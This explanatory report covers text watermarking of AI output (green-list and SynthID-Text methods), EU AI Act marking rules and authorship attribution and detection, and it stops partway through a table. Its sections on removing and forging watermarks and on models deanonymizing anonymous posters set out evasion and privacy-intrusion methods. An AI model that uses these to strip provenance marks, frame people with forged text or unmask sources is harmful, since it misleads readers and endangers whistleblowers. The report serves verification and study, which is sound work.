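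If 130 of a text's 200 words are green, and chance would give half, *z* is (130 − 100)/√50, or about 4.2. If each word were an independent coin toss, an unmarked text would reach 130 about once in 75,000 times. But words in real text aren't independent, and *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) warns that this *z*-score produces more false positives than the theory predicts.

### SynthID-Text

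Google and Anthropic both use versions of SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, published in *Nature*. It picks each token through a knockout tournament:

1. The program combines the secret key with the last four tokens to make a seed.
2. From the seed, it gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1 for each round of the tournament.
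3. It draws candidates at random using the model's own probabilities. A three-round tournament needs eight, and a likely word may fill several of the places.
4. It pairs the candidates. A candidate with a 1 for that round beats one with a 0, and chance settles ties.
5. The winners go through to the next round, and the program writes the last one left.

To check a text, the program looks up the zeros and ones for its tokens and averages them. Unmarked text averages about 0.5. In a first-round match between two different words, the winner has a 1 unless both words have a 0, so 75% of winners have a 1. If both candidates are the same word, 50% do. For two equally likely words, half the matches are between different words, and the average is 0.625. If one word has a 99% chance, the average falls to 0.505. Extra rounds add evidence, but each adds less than the one before. Dathathri and colleagues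 generally used 30 rounds.

The tournament leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average when each match has two candidates. Google tested this on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, half of them watermarked, and found no significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The watermark therefore doesn't help readers who recognise AI text by its habits. Google can also put more than two candidates in each match, which makes the watermark easier to detect but lowers the text's quality somewhat.

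### Short and factual passages

The green-list test's ability to detect a watermark depends on the text's length and subject. The table assumes that the model picks a green word 65% of the time when it has a real choice.

| Marked text | Words | Green words | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post with free choice throughout | 200 | 130 | 4.2 |
| Comment with free choice throughout | 40 | 26 | 1.9 |
| Post in which half the words have no alternative | 200 | 115 | 2.1 |
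| Longer post in which half the words have no alternative | 800 | 460 | 4.2 |

About 4% of unmarked 40-word comments would have at least 26 green words, so that result would be poor grounds for an accusation. In the third row, the 100 forced words are green only as often as expected by chance, which weakens the evidence from the other words. The text has to be four times as long to provide equally strong evidence.

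A watermark cannot influence word choice where only one word is correct. Anthropic's example is the title of Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". Reports of AI safety incidents contain many such words, including product names, dates, error messages and commands. A personal essay about the dangers of AI would give a model much more freedom in word choice than a technical account of the same length.

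Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) measured how well detection works in practice in *Watermarks Without Verification*. They ran the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 500 open-ended questions. They set the detection threshold to flag 1% of unwatermarked text.

| Text | Share of marked text caught |
|---|---|
| Prose, 200 tokens | 39% on both models |
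| Prose, 400 tokens | 59% (Gemma), 56% (Llama) |

Detection of watermarked computer code was only slightly better than guessing, with AUROC values of 0.55 and 0.57. A model has few choices when it writes code, and 25% to 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark.

These results are poor next to Pangram's, which needs no key and missed at most 2% of even shorter texts in the Chicago benchmark. But Nemecek and colleagues used the simplest scoring rule, a plain average, and Google also distributes a trained detector that may do better. Neither Google nor Anthropic has published error rates for the detector it uses in practice, so the 39% figure is reason for caution about 200-token posts but can't be taken as an estimate for Claude.

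### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission. Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable, as far as technically feasible. They had until 2 December to make older models comply, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*.

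The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out one way to comply. Companies may use other methods, but must then show regulators that these are adequate. For images and other files, the Code generally requires both a watermark and a signed label in the file's metadata. Plain text can't carry such a label, so a watermark is enough. Signatories must watermark text longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 words), although the Code says the result may be less reliable than for very long text.

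About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. The European Commission's (2026) list, updated on 18 November, has 266 signatories, but only 103 of them signed the section for providers, which contains the watermarking commitments. Those 103 include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list does not include xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, or the Chinese company DeepSeek.

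A watermark is different from a label that readers can see. Article 50 separately requires publishers to label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) points out the odd result that a news site can publish a fully AI-written article about an AI incident without a label if an editor has approved it, while Claude may mark an email it only proofread. The Act does not require marking the email.

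### Which companies mark text

Anthropic has disclosed the most about its text watermark. The company marks text from supported models worldwide, both in its own products and when customers reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. It began with models released after 2 August and then added the watermark to older ones. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. For six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. Text that older models wrote before Anthropic added the watermark remains unmarked.

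Outsiders have had trouble confirming any of this. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) looked for the watermark's side effects because he had no access to Anthropic's detector. He had Claude models write out forty-digit numbers that differed only in the last digit, and choose one of four fruits after each number. If the watermark depends on the preceding tokens, a given last digit should favour the same fruit however the sentence began.

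The share of answers naming the most popular fruit varied by 57 percentage points depending on the last digit for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic said was watermarked. It varied by 12 points for Claude Sonnet 5, which was then unmarked. Anthropic later added Sonnet 5 to its list of watermarked models, and when Desyatirikov repeated the test in November, the variation had risen to 47 points, in a pattern much like Fable's. That change within one model is good evidence of a watermark. The audit's formal result was still inconclusive because Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and had refused some numbers more than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no effect after Anthropic listed it as watermarked, and an unmarked model from another company varied by 59 points in a similar test.

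Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024. According to Search Engine Journal, Google says the watermark covers text from the Gemini app and website. Developers can download the SynthID-Text code, but they can't use it to identify Gemini's text without Google's key.

OpenAI's position on text is less clear. It built a text watermark years ago but did not release it, explaining in 2024 that it feared even a low false positive rate would wrongly flag a lot of text at its scale. It also feared that the watermark would disproportionately affect non-native speakers, who rely more on AI to write. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI's marking still focused on images and audio. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, reported that the company had told ChatGPT users it planned to expand its marking, and the think tank CEPA later wrote that OpenAI was testing watermarks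 on ChatGPT's responses. The public tool described in OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* checks uploaded images, so it can't help someone check the text of a suspicious post.

Meta, Microsoft and Mistral have made the same commitment by signing the Code, but that doesn't mean a particular post carries a watermark. In September, Nemecek and colleagues described SynthID-Text as the only text watermark in use at consumer scale.

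### What a check can show

If Anthropic's detector finds a watermark, Claude probably processed the text. Anthropic says the check cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. A translation by Claude carries a full watermark because Claude chose every word. A genuine account that Claude translated would therefore get the same result as one Claude invented.

Proofreading is a harder case. Axios warned that press officers who use Claude to clean up their own drafts could leave an AI signature in them. Anthropic replied that if Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, the watermark can exist only in those corrections, which may be too few to detect. Both can be right, depending on how much Claude changes. Nemecek and colleagues found few published error rates for text that a person wrote and a model then edited.

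Finding no watermark shows very little about who wrote a text. It may come from a person, another company's model, an older version of Claude, or a thorough rewrite of Claude's output. Suppose Claude wrote 10% of the posts in a forum, all about 200 tokens long, and the detector had the error rates that Nemecek and colleagues measured. Finding a watermark would raise the probability that Claude wrote a post from 10% to 81%. Finding none would lower it only to 6.4%, and would not show whether ChatGPT wrote the post.

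A watermark check has one clear advantage over detectors that judge style. Someone who naturally writes like a chatbot is no more likely than anyone else to match a secret key. The earlier finding that detectors flagged many non-native writers therefore doesn't directly apply to watermarks, unless those writers used the model. False positives can still add up, because each company has its own key and a newsroom that doesn't know which model to suspect has to run several checks. If five companies' detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of human posts, independently of one another, at least one would flag almost 5% of human posts.

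An anonymous source might also worry that the watermark could reveal who they are. Anthropic says it contains no information about the user, the organisation or the conversation. Nemecek and colleagues explain that outsiders can't confirm this, because a company could give each customer a different key and identify the customer by finding which key matches, without adding anything to the text. They have no evidence that Anthropic does this, but only an audit of its keys could rule it out.

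### Removing a watermark

Light editing weakens a watermark, and where the edits fall matters as much as how many there are. In the published version of SynthID-Text, the check at each position depends on a token and the four before it, so changing one token can disrupt the check at five positions. Replacing 10% of the tokens at random leaves about 59% of positions intact (0.9⁵), and replacing 20% leaves about 33%. Rewriting one paragraph of a long post does much less damage than putting a synonym into every sentence. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many preceding tokens its version uses.

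A watermark also survives better in longer text. If 59% of positions remain intact in the green-list example, *z* falls from 4.2 to about 2.5 for 200 words. For 800 words with the same share of green words, it would fall from 8.5 to 5, which is still strong evidence.

Heavier rewriting damages a watermark more. According to Nemecek and colleagues' review of earlier research, paraphrasing with a second model greatly weakens it, and translation with an unmarked tool removes it. A more targeted method, described in United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof*, finds the words where the model had the most choice and rewrites only those, since they carry most of the evidence. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) go further in *Watermarking*, saying that no watermark can withstand someone who keeps adapting their attempts to remove it. But not every tool that promises to remove a watermark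 works. One that appeared after Anthropic's announcement collected more than 10,000 stars on the software site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it had any effect.

Anyone can produce text without a watermark by downloading an open-weight model and running it on their own computer, where they control how it picks each word. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing watermarks on such models is difficult. An influence campaign can therefore avoid watermarking, although an ordinary Claude user cannot switch the watermark off.

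### Forging a watermark

A forger can also put a watermark on text that a person wrote. Researchers at ETH Zurich sent many queries to watermarked models and learned enough about the pattern to imitate it. The researchers could add a false watermark to human text more than 80% of the time, for less than $50 in queries, according to United Nations University. MIT Technology Review's *It’s easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* (2024) noted that false watermarks could fool people into trusting text they shouldn't. The experiment came two years before Anthropic introduced its watermark, so the 80% figure doesn't apply directly to Claude.

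In a cruder forgery, someone without the key could take a genuine 200-word statement by Claude and replace ten consecutive words with a threat. In the green-list example, this would lower *z* only from 4.2 to about 3.9, so the text would still pass as Claude's. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) describes a trade-off between watermarks that survive editing, which let people attribute altered text to the company, and unforgeable signatures, which are easy to remove. A watermark on an alarming chatbot transcript is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot wrote the alarming sentence.

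### Checking a viral post

Suppose a reader finds a 600-word post in which an unnamed engineer describes an AI agent breaking out of a test environment. An ordinary reader can currently paste it into Pangram but cannot check it for Claude's watermark, because Anthropic's detector is in private preview. It is open to organisations such as regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational institutions, and to some business customers. The Code allows signatories to restrict access to text detectors temporarily, because unreliable results could mislead the public. Signatories must give journalists, fact-checkers and researchers free access with unlimited checks.

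A newsroom that already has access could probably get an answer quickly, since checking for this kind of watermark takes little computing power and doesn't require running the language model. A newsroom without access has to fill in a request form, and Anthropic's page doesn't list a waiting time. Desyatirikov was still waiting for access when he published his audit in November. Matt Shumer's essay on AI and jobs reached a huge audience within two days, so a newsroom that applies only after a post goes viral may well be too late.

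The newsroom would also have to approach each company separately, because the companies don't share a detector. If it found a watermark, the Code would entitle it to a signed result with a timestamp and a digital fingerprint of the text, so that other people could confirm which version it had checked. Even full access would help little with a two-sentence post, because the text is too short for a reliable result and the Code doesn't require companies to mark it.

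If the engineer's post quotes long messages from a Claude agent, the newsroom should check the quotations separately, since they could trigger a positive result for the whole post. A watermark in the quotations would support the claim that they came from Claude, even if the engineer wrote the rest without AI.

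## Identifying the author or model behind a text

A watermark match points to one company's model, but most text has no watermark, so identifying the model or person behind it means working from the words. This is called authorship attribution, and its difficulty depends largely on the list of candidates. With a closed list, an investigator already knows that one of, say, six people wrote the text and only has to find the best match, whereas with an open list the author could be anybody. For an anonymous post from "an engineer at an AI company", the company's staff are a closed list only if the poster really works there, which is usually what people want to find out.

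### Counting small words

Stylometry measures writing style, mostly through function words such as "the", "of" and "but". People use these words without thinking, and how often they use them depends little on the subject. The founding case is the *Federalist Papers*, 77 newspaper essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published anonymously in 1787 and 1788. Hamilton and Madison disputed the authorship of 12 of them.

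In *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, Mosteller and Wallace (1963) looked for writing habits that distinguished Hamilton from Madison. Sentence length was useless, since Hamilton averaged 34.55 words and Madison 34.59. Words like "war" were risky because their use depended on the topic. The best single word was "upon", which Hamilton used about three times per 1,000 words and Madison about once per 6,000. They chose and weighted their words using half of the papers whose author they knew, and checked the result on the other half. They concluded that Madison wrote all 12 disputed essays.

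Burrows's Delta, a simpler method from 2002, compares a disputed text with each candidate's known writing. It first converts the rate of each common word to a *z*-score, which shows how unusual that rate is:

*z* = (rate in the text − average rate in all the texts) / standard deviation

Delta is then the average gap between the two sets of scores over *m* words:

Δ = (1/*m*) × Σ |*z*(disputed text) − *z*(candidate)|

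The candidate with the lowest Delta is the best match. Without the division by the standard deviation, "the" would outweigh the other words because it is so common. Here is an invented example with three words and two candidates, Ana and Ben. Rates are per 1,000 words, with *z*-scores in brackets.

| Word | Average (standard deviation) | Ana | Ben | Disputed post | Gap to Ana | Gap to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
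| the | 55 (8) | 63 (+1) | 47 (−1) | 59 (+0.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| of | 28 (4) | 30 (+0.5) | 22 (−1.5) | 32 (+1) | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| but | 5 (1) | 4 (−1) | 7 (+2) | 6 (+1) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Delta | | | | | 1.0 | 1.67 |

The rate of "but" points to Ben. However, the other two words outweigh it, so Delta attributes the text to Ana. Real studies use between 50 and several hundred words, because an author's habits can change a lot from one text to another. Dickens, for example, used "I" about 8 times per 1,000 words in *Oliver Twist* and 15 times in *The Mystery of Edwin Drood* (Savoy, 2026, *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts*). A test of that word alone would have attributed the novels to different authors. People make the same mistake when they claim to recognise an anonymous poster by a favourite word.

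Delta works well when it has enough text and a short list of possible authors. In *Stylometric Analysis of Early Modern Period English Plays* (2016), it picked the right playwright from six candidates 91.3% of the time, although the researchers had chosen the number of words that gave the best accuracy.

### Telling models apart

Language models also have identifiable writing habits. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 responses from each of five chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3). They trained a classifier on 10,000 responses per model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

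Much of the evidence was in word choice. ChatGPT favoured "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". With punctuation removed and the words shuffled, accuracy was still 88.9%. It was above 91% after another model paraphrased the responses or translated them into Chinese, but 58.1% after that model summarised them in one paragraph. However, Sun and colleagues trained a new classifier for each kind of rewriting, which an investigator can't do without knowing how a post was rewritten.

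Those five models are now old, and the test used a closed list of possible authors. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested current models without such a list. They generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models from 11 companies, then asked several leading models who had written each one.

| Model naming the source | Right company, text from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI | Right company, text from the other eight | Right exact model, all texts |
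|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |

The models attributed fairly consistent habits to each model family. They described GPT as hedging its claims and leaving out the comma before "and" in a list, Claude as witty and tending to put spaces around its dashes, and Gemini as prone to clichés and invented sources. For new models, they could rarely identify more than the company. Fable 5.2 identified the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

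The answer "Claude" is also less informative than a reader might infer from the 99.8% figure. All three models attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If a forum had equal numbers of posts by Claude and Kimi K3, an attribution to Claude would be right only about half the time. One possible reason for this confusion is distillation, in which a company trains its model on another model's output. When Sun and colleagues trained two models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%.

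Identifying a model is easier in a live chat than from a finished post, because the person can ask the chatbot questions. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) cites a method that identifies 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy from eight prepared exchanges.

### Putting names to anonymous accounts

Stylometry deliberately ignores what a text is about. Language models can also use its content, such as mentions of a city, a former employer or an unusual hobby. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tested this in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to an AI agent with web search. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly declined to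 answer for the rest. It correctly identified 67% of the users (its recall), and 90% of the names it gave were right (its precision). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

A second experiment tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. One model extracted biographical details, a search program found the 100 most similar accounts, and further models chose a match and rated their confidence in it. At 99% precision, this method found 45.1% of the people, compared with 0.1% for an older method that matched lists of attributes.

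These people had publicly linked their accounts to their names, so they were probably easier to find than people who are trying to hide, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. Every one of them also had a match in the pool. When that isn't certain, precision can fall sharply:

precision = (*p* × *t*) / (*p* × *t* + *p* × *w* + (1 − *p*) × *n*)

Here *p* is the probability that the person sought is in the pool. For people in the pool, *t* is the share named correctly and *w* is the share named wrongly. For people outside it, *n* is the share the system wrongly matches to somebody in the pool. The second experiment's results imply a *w* of about 0.5%. If *n* were 1% and only 1 in 100 of the people sought were in the pool, precision would drop from 99% to about 31%. A stricter confidence threshold can restore precision, but the system will then find fewer people.

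Desai and colleagues gave a model a single text, with no web search and no list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous peer reviews written for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authorship had ever been public, so the model can't have memorised the answers. It also gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments.

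Identifying an author depends on the model already being familiar with their writing. On Reddit, Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same community over the past year, but 2% of comments by people who hadn't posted there. Its reported confidence helped indicate whether an answer was correct. On the public texts, when it reported at least 25% confidence, it was right 87% of the time.

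### What breaks attribution

Attribution, like detection, is harder with short texts. Mosteller and Wallace found that a simple random process (the Poisson distribution) described Hamilton's use of "upon" fairly well. Under that model, Madison would be nearly 300 times as likely as Hamilton to write a 2,000-word essay without the word, but less than twice as likely to write a 200-word post without it. Savoy estimates that stylometry becomes unreliable below about 5,000 words, and most posts are far shorter. Language models need less text because they also use content, but Fable 5.2 still named the author of only 14% of stories under 500 words, compared with 43% of those over 4,000.

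Leaving the true author out of the candidates is more dangerous, because many methods always name someone. If neither Ana nor Ben wrote the disputed post, Delta will still pick Ana. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data, their classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's responses to ChatGPT. Savoy describes a safer procedure, which compares the disputed text with the suspect's writing and with that of "impostors", other authors who serve as a control group. It repeats the comparison hundreds of times, each time using a random half of the words, and counts how often the suspect is the better match. In Savoy's version, a score above 80% counts as a match, a score below 50% can count as a rejection, and anything in between is inconclusive. This procedure also needs long texts; Savoy used chunks of 5,000 words.

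Editing by other people can obscure an author's writing habits. *The Non-Traditional Case for the Authorship of the Twelve Disputed "Federalist" Papers* criticises earlier studies partly on these grounds, and quotes an editor of the essays on "nearly a thousand small changes". A chatbot can now make as many changes in seconds, for millions of writers at once. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to hide their authors' style. On a smaller set of private peer reviews, the rewriting cut the share of authors that two leading models could name from about 41% to 15%. On Reddit comments, Opus 5.5's success rate fell less, from 16.8% to 10.4%, and it could still name many of the writers it knew best.

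Shared source material causes a similar problem. Savoy used Delta to test whether one person wrote both Luke's Gospel and the Acts of the Apostles. With Matthew's Gospel among the candidates, Delta always matched Luke to Matthew, with an estimated probability of 94.5% in one run, because the two gospels share many passages. After Savoy removed Matthew and Mark, the best match was Acts. Two posts about an AI safety incident could likewise look like one person's work if both quote the same press release or the same agent's log.

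Deliberate imitation can point an investigator to an innocent person. Opus 5.5 wrote comments in the style of 565 Reddit users, given only their usernames and the community. It knew 166 of these users well and had recognised them from their real comments. For 45% of those 166, it attributed at least one of two fakes to the user being imitated. No people judged the fakes, so the test doesn't show that they would deceive readers. But if a leak about an AI company sounds like one of its well-known critics, a model may have written it to imitate that critic.

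### An anonymous insider's claim

In January 2026, a Reddit user claiming to be a software engineer at an unnamed food-delivery company alleged that the company gave drivers a "desperation score" and offered lower pay to those who seemed to need the work most. The post got about 86,000 upvotes. Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* describes how the reporter Casey Newton tried to verify it.

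Newton contacted the poster, who sent a photograph of an Uber Eats employee badge and an 18-page "confidential" technical report. The report fooled Newton at first. He asked whether a colleague could help explain it, and the poster answered "Not really". Newton then uploaded the badge to Gemini, which found Google's watermark in the image. When he asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the poster said goodbye and later deleted the messaging account. A former engineer at a ridesharing company also read the report and pointed out mistakes about how such companies work. Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated* reported that The Verge, a technology news site, had received a badge that also appeared to be AI-generated.

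There was some evidence in the text too. The Verge judged the 586-word post "most likely AI-generated", according to Slashdot's *Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an AI Scam*, and readers noticed that the poster's replies were in much worse English than the post. Both would also fit a real engineer with poor English who asked a chatbot for help. The fake badge and the refusal to give a name were much stronger evidence, and Newton got them only by contacting the poster.

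The same limits apply to an anonymous post about an AI company. Text analysis could suggest that a model wrote the post and perhaps which company made the model. With enough writing to compare, it could show whether two accounts probably belong to the same person, or whether a post resembles a particular employee's public writing. It can't show that the author works at the company, or that an AI agent did what the post describes. Those claims need evidence that the poster doesn't control, such as confirmation from a colleague the reporter found independently, or logs that match a customer's own records. A long technical document used to be persuasive because it took so much work to fake, but Newton points out that a model can now produce one in minutes.

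Attribution tools are also a greater threat to real insiders than to hoaxers. Someone who invents a story from a new account may have no other writing for a model to recognise, but a researcher at an AI company may well have published papers and written peer reviews, like the ICML reviewers whom Fable 5.2 could name more than half the time. The researcher could ask a chatbot to disguise the post's style, but a detector would then be more likely to flag it, and readers might dismiss a true account as fake. A reporter can check a source's name and keep it secret, as Newton offered to do. Readers who use a model to identify a post's author can expose that person without learning whether the story is true.

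## AI-written text in the debate about AI risk

There seems to be no published test of how well readers or detectors recognise AI-written text about AI risk. The closest evidence is an anecdote from LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish. In March 2023 a user posted an AI-written essay on a topic in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and it received some upvotes. When the user later suggested repeating the experiment with newer models, a moderator replied that the forum already got four or five AI-written submissions a day, and that they were much worse than the human ones. The user asked how the moderators knew they hadn't missed any. Moderators can only judge the AI text they notice, so their impression doesn't show how often they miss it.

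### Borrowing results from other writing

Error rates for AI-risk text therefore have to be estimated from writing on other subjects, which seems reasonable for long pieces in English. Most AI-risk text belongs to familiar genres, such as opinion essays, news reports and research papers, and the best detectors rarely flag human writing in any of them. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, the detector Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion articles (0.10%) that three national newspapers had published before December 2022. Nobody has checked whether detectors are as accurate on essays about AI as on essays about other subjects, but the subject would have to make a very large difference to raise the error rate from 0.1% to several per cent.

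Some detectors have done much worse on new material than on their benchmark, though. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* tested an open detector from Pangram, set to flag 1% of human text in a benchmark, on web pages from before 2022, when AI text was very rare. The detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that contained English and at least one other language. The false flags were concentrated on particular websites, which suggests that page templates set off the detector more than the writing did. Pangram's commercial detector made almost no false flags on a sample of the same pages.

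Layout may matter for the commercial version too. In informal trials, Las Vergnas reordered the paragraphs of an AI-written text, and its Pangram score fell from 89% AI to 65% or 79%, depending on the order. Removing four subheadings from another text cut its score from 50% to 32%. These single examples can't provide an error rate. But forum posts about AI risk often have many headings and lists, so it would be unwise to give much weight to a small difference between two posts' scores.

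Detectors will probably miss AI-written technical accounts of AI behaviour more often than they falsely flag human-written ones. Epoch AI found that three detectors missed 24% to 29% of AI imitations of scientific writing, while two of them flagged no human scientific passages. Detectors are likely to make both kinds of error on short comments about AI risk, as they do with short comments on other subjects.

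AI-risk text also quotes chatbots more than most writing does. These quotations might lead a detector to label an article partly AI-written, but a detector can also miss them. Las Vergnas ran Pangram on a 2024 journal article that openly included a text by ChatGPT, and it rated the whole document 93% human. Some segments it confidently labelled human contained passages credited to ChatGPT. In a similar case from the newspaper study, Pangram labelled a local news article human although it included an apparently AI-generated quotation that someone had probably sent to the reporter. When an article is about what a chatbot said, a verdict on the whole document is therefore weak evidence about either the journalist's words or the chatbot's.

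People who write about AI risk may also use AI more than other writers. This is a guess supported only by examples. One LessWrong user estimated that Claude accounted for 40% to 50% of their thinking process. Another praised two essays about AI by Jan Kulveit, who had credited Claude with the writing. If the guess is right, AI writes a larger share of the text about AI risk than of similar text on other subjects, so a flag is more likely to be correct. More of the text would also mix human and AI wording, and a yes-or-no verdict is least informative for mixed text.

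Another problem is that people who spend hours a day reading chatbot prose may start to write like it, as one LessWrong commenter suggested in 2025. Detectors would then flag their unaided writing more often than they flag old essays. This would be harder to measure, because most of the false positive rates for leading detectors come from text written before ChatGPT, which cannot show the effect.

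Researchers could easily fill part of this gap by running a detector on several thousand LessWrong essays about AI risk published before ChatGPT, which would directly measure the false positive rate for this subject. If the detector flagged none of 3,000 essays, the true rate would probably be below 0.1%. Detectors that rely on perplexity might do badly on these essays because language models may have been trained on them. To measure how often detectors miss AI-written text, researchers would also need new AI-written essays on the same subjects, including imitations of well-known authors.

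### Estimating how much text is AI-written

To interpret a flag, a reader also needs the base rate. An imperfect detector can provide an estimate if its error rates are known. Suppose that a share *b* of the texts in a collection is AI-written. A detector with a false positive rate *f* and a false negative rate *m* will flag a share *F* of the whole collection, made up of correct and false flags:

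*F* = *b* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*) × *f*

Solving for *b* gives

*b* = (*F* − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *m*)

or, in words, (flagged share − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate). The numerator removes flags that the detector would have produced even if people had written everything. The denominator adjusts for the AI text it misses and for the fact that only human texts can produce false flags.

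Epidemiologists use this formula, called the Rogan–Gladen adjustment, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) applies it to computer science papers. One of the study's two detection methods flagged a noticeable amount of AI text in papers from before chatbots were common. The researchers used those papers to estimate the method's false positive rate and corrected the figures for later papers.

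The formula can give a good estimate of the share of AI-written text in a large collection even when no single flag is reliable, though it can't show which texts are AI-written. It works only if the error rates apply to that collection. Suppose the open detector from the web study flagged 30% of a set of bilingual pages and caught 72% of AI text, roughly its rate on one English benchmark. The formula would estimate that 41% of the pages were AI-written using the 1% false positive rate from the detector's benchmark setting, but about 3% using the 28.5% rate measured on real bilingual pages.

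### Guest essays in three newspapers

In *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, Albergotti (2026) used Pangram to check 310 guest essays that the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post* published over about a month. The tool rated 10 essays at least 80% AI-generated and another 40 partly AI-generated. The table applies the formula to both counts, assuming Pangram misses 10% of AI text.

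| False positive rate | Estimated share from the 10 "AI" essays | Estimated share from all 50 flagged essays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.5% | 17.8% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 17.0% |
| 3% | 0.3% | 15.1% |

The smaller count depends heavily on the false positive rate. Ten essays are 3.2% of 310, so a detector that wrongly flagged 3% of human essays would produce nearly all ten flags by mistake. If the false positive rate were above 3.2%, the estimate would be negative, which means only that false flags could account for the whole count. The larger count is much less sensitive to the rate, because nine or ten false flags would be a small part of 50.

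The 0.1% row is the most realistic because it matches Pangram's false positive rate on the 5,029 older opinion articles from the same three newspapers. That test counted an article as flagged even if Pangram called it only "mixed", so the false positive rate for the stricter "AI" label should be lower. However, Albergotti may have used a newer version of Pangram. The small sample causes more uncertainty than the false positive rate does. At a 0.1% false positive rate, a 95% range for the share of mostly AI-written essays runs from about 1.8% to 6.4%.

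The miss rate affects the estimate less. If Pangram missed 25% of AI-written essays instead of 10%, the estimate in the first row would rise from 3.5% to 4.2%. Careful imitation could make the true miss rate higher, since some guest authors have published enough for a model to copy their style.

The formula also assumes that each essay clearly is or isn't AI-written, and one of the ten flagged authors disputed the label on his. The provost of Dartmouth College, whose *Washington Post* essay Pangram rated 100% AI, told Albergotti that he had written it from his own thinking and then used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar. He also said that he comes from Venezuela and pointed to evidence that detectors are biased against non-native speakers. The flag may be correct if ChatGPT replaced most of his wording, but he could honestly have regarded its work as editing. The *Post*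 asked guest writers to confirm that they had not used AI to create or manipulate their submissions.

Other authors deny using AI at all. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*, describes a November essay by the psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert. Pangram rated over 70% of it AI-generated and gave several of his other recent articles scores above 90%. Alpert said he had not used AI for any of them. This many flags are strong evidence of AI use unless his natural style resembles a chatbot's. Running Pangram on anything he published before ChatGPT would help test whether it does.

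These figures cover essays on all subjects, and the rate for essays about AI is probably higher. In the newspaper study, Pangram flagged 9.0% of science and technology opinion pieces in 2025, up from 1.2% a year earlier and the highest share for any topic. Politicians, executives and scientists used AI the most, while Pangram flagged under 0.5% of pieces by veteran columnists. Guest essays about the dangers of AI often come from people in those three occupations, so a reader could reasonably assume a higher base rate of AI use in these essays than in staff columns.

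### News reports, web pages and social media

The same study checked 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% AI-generated and 3.9% mixed.

| Topic | Articles flagged as AI-generated or mixed |
|---|---|
| Weather | 27.7% |
| Science and technology | 16.1% |
| Health | 11.7% |
| All topics | 9.1% |
| Religion | 5.3% |
| Crime, law and justice | 5.2% |
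| Conflict and war | 4.3% |

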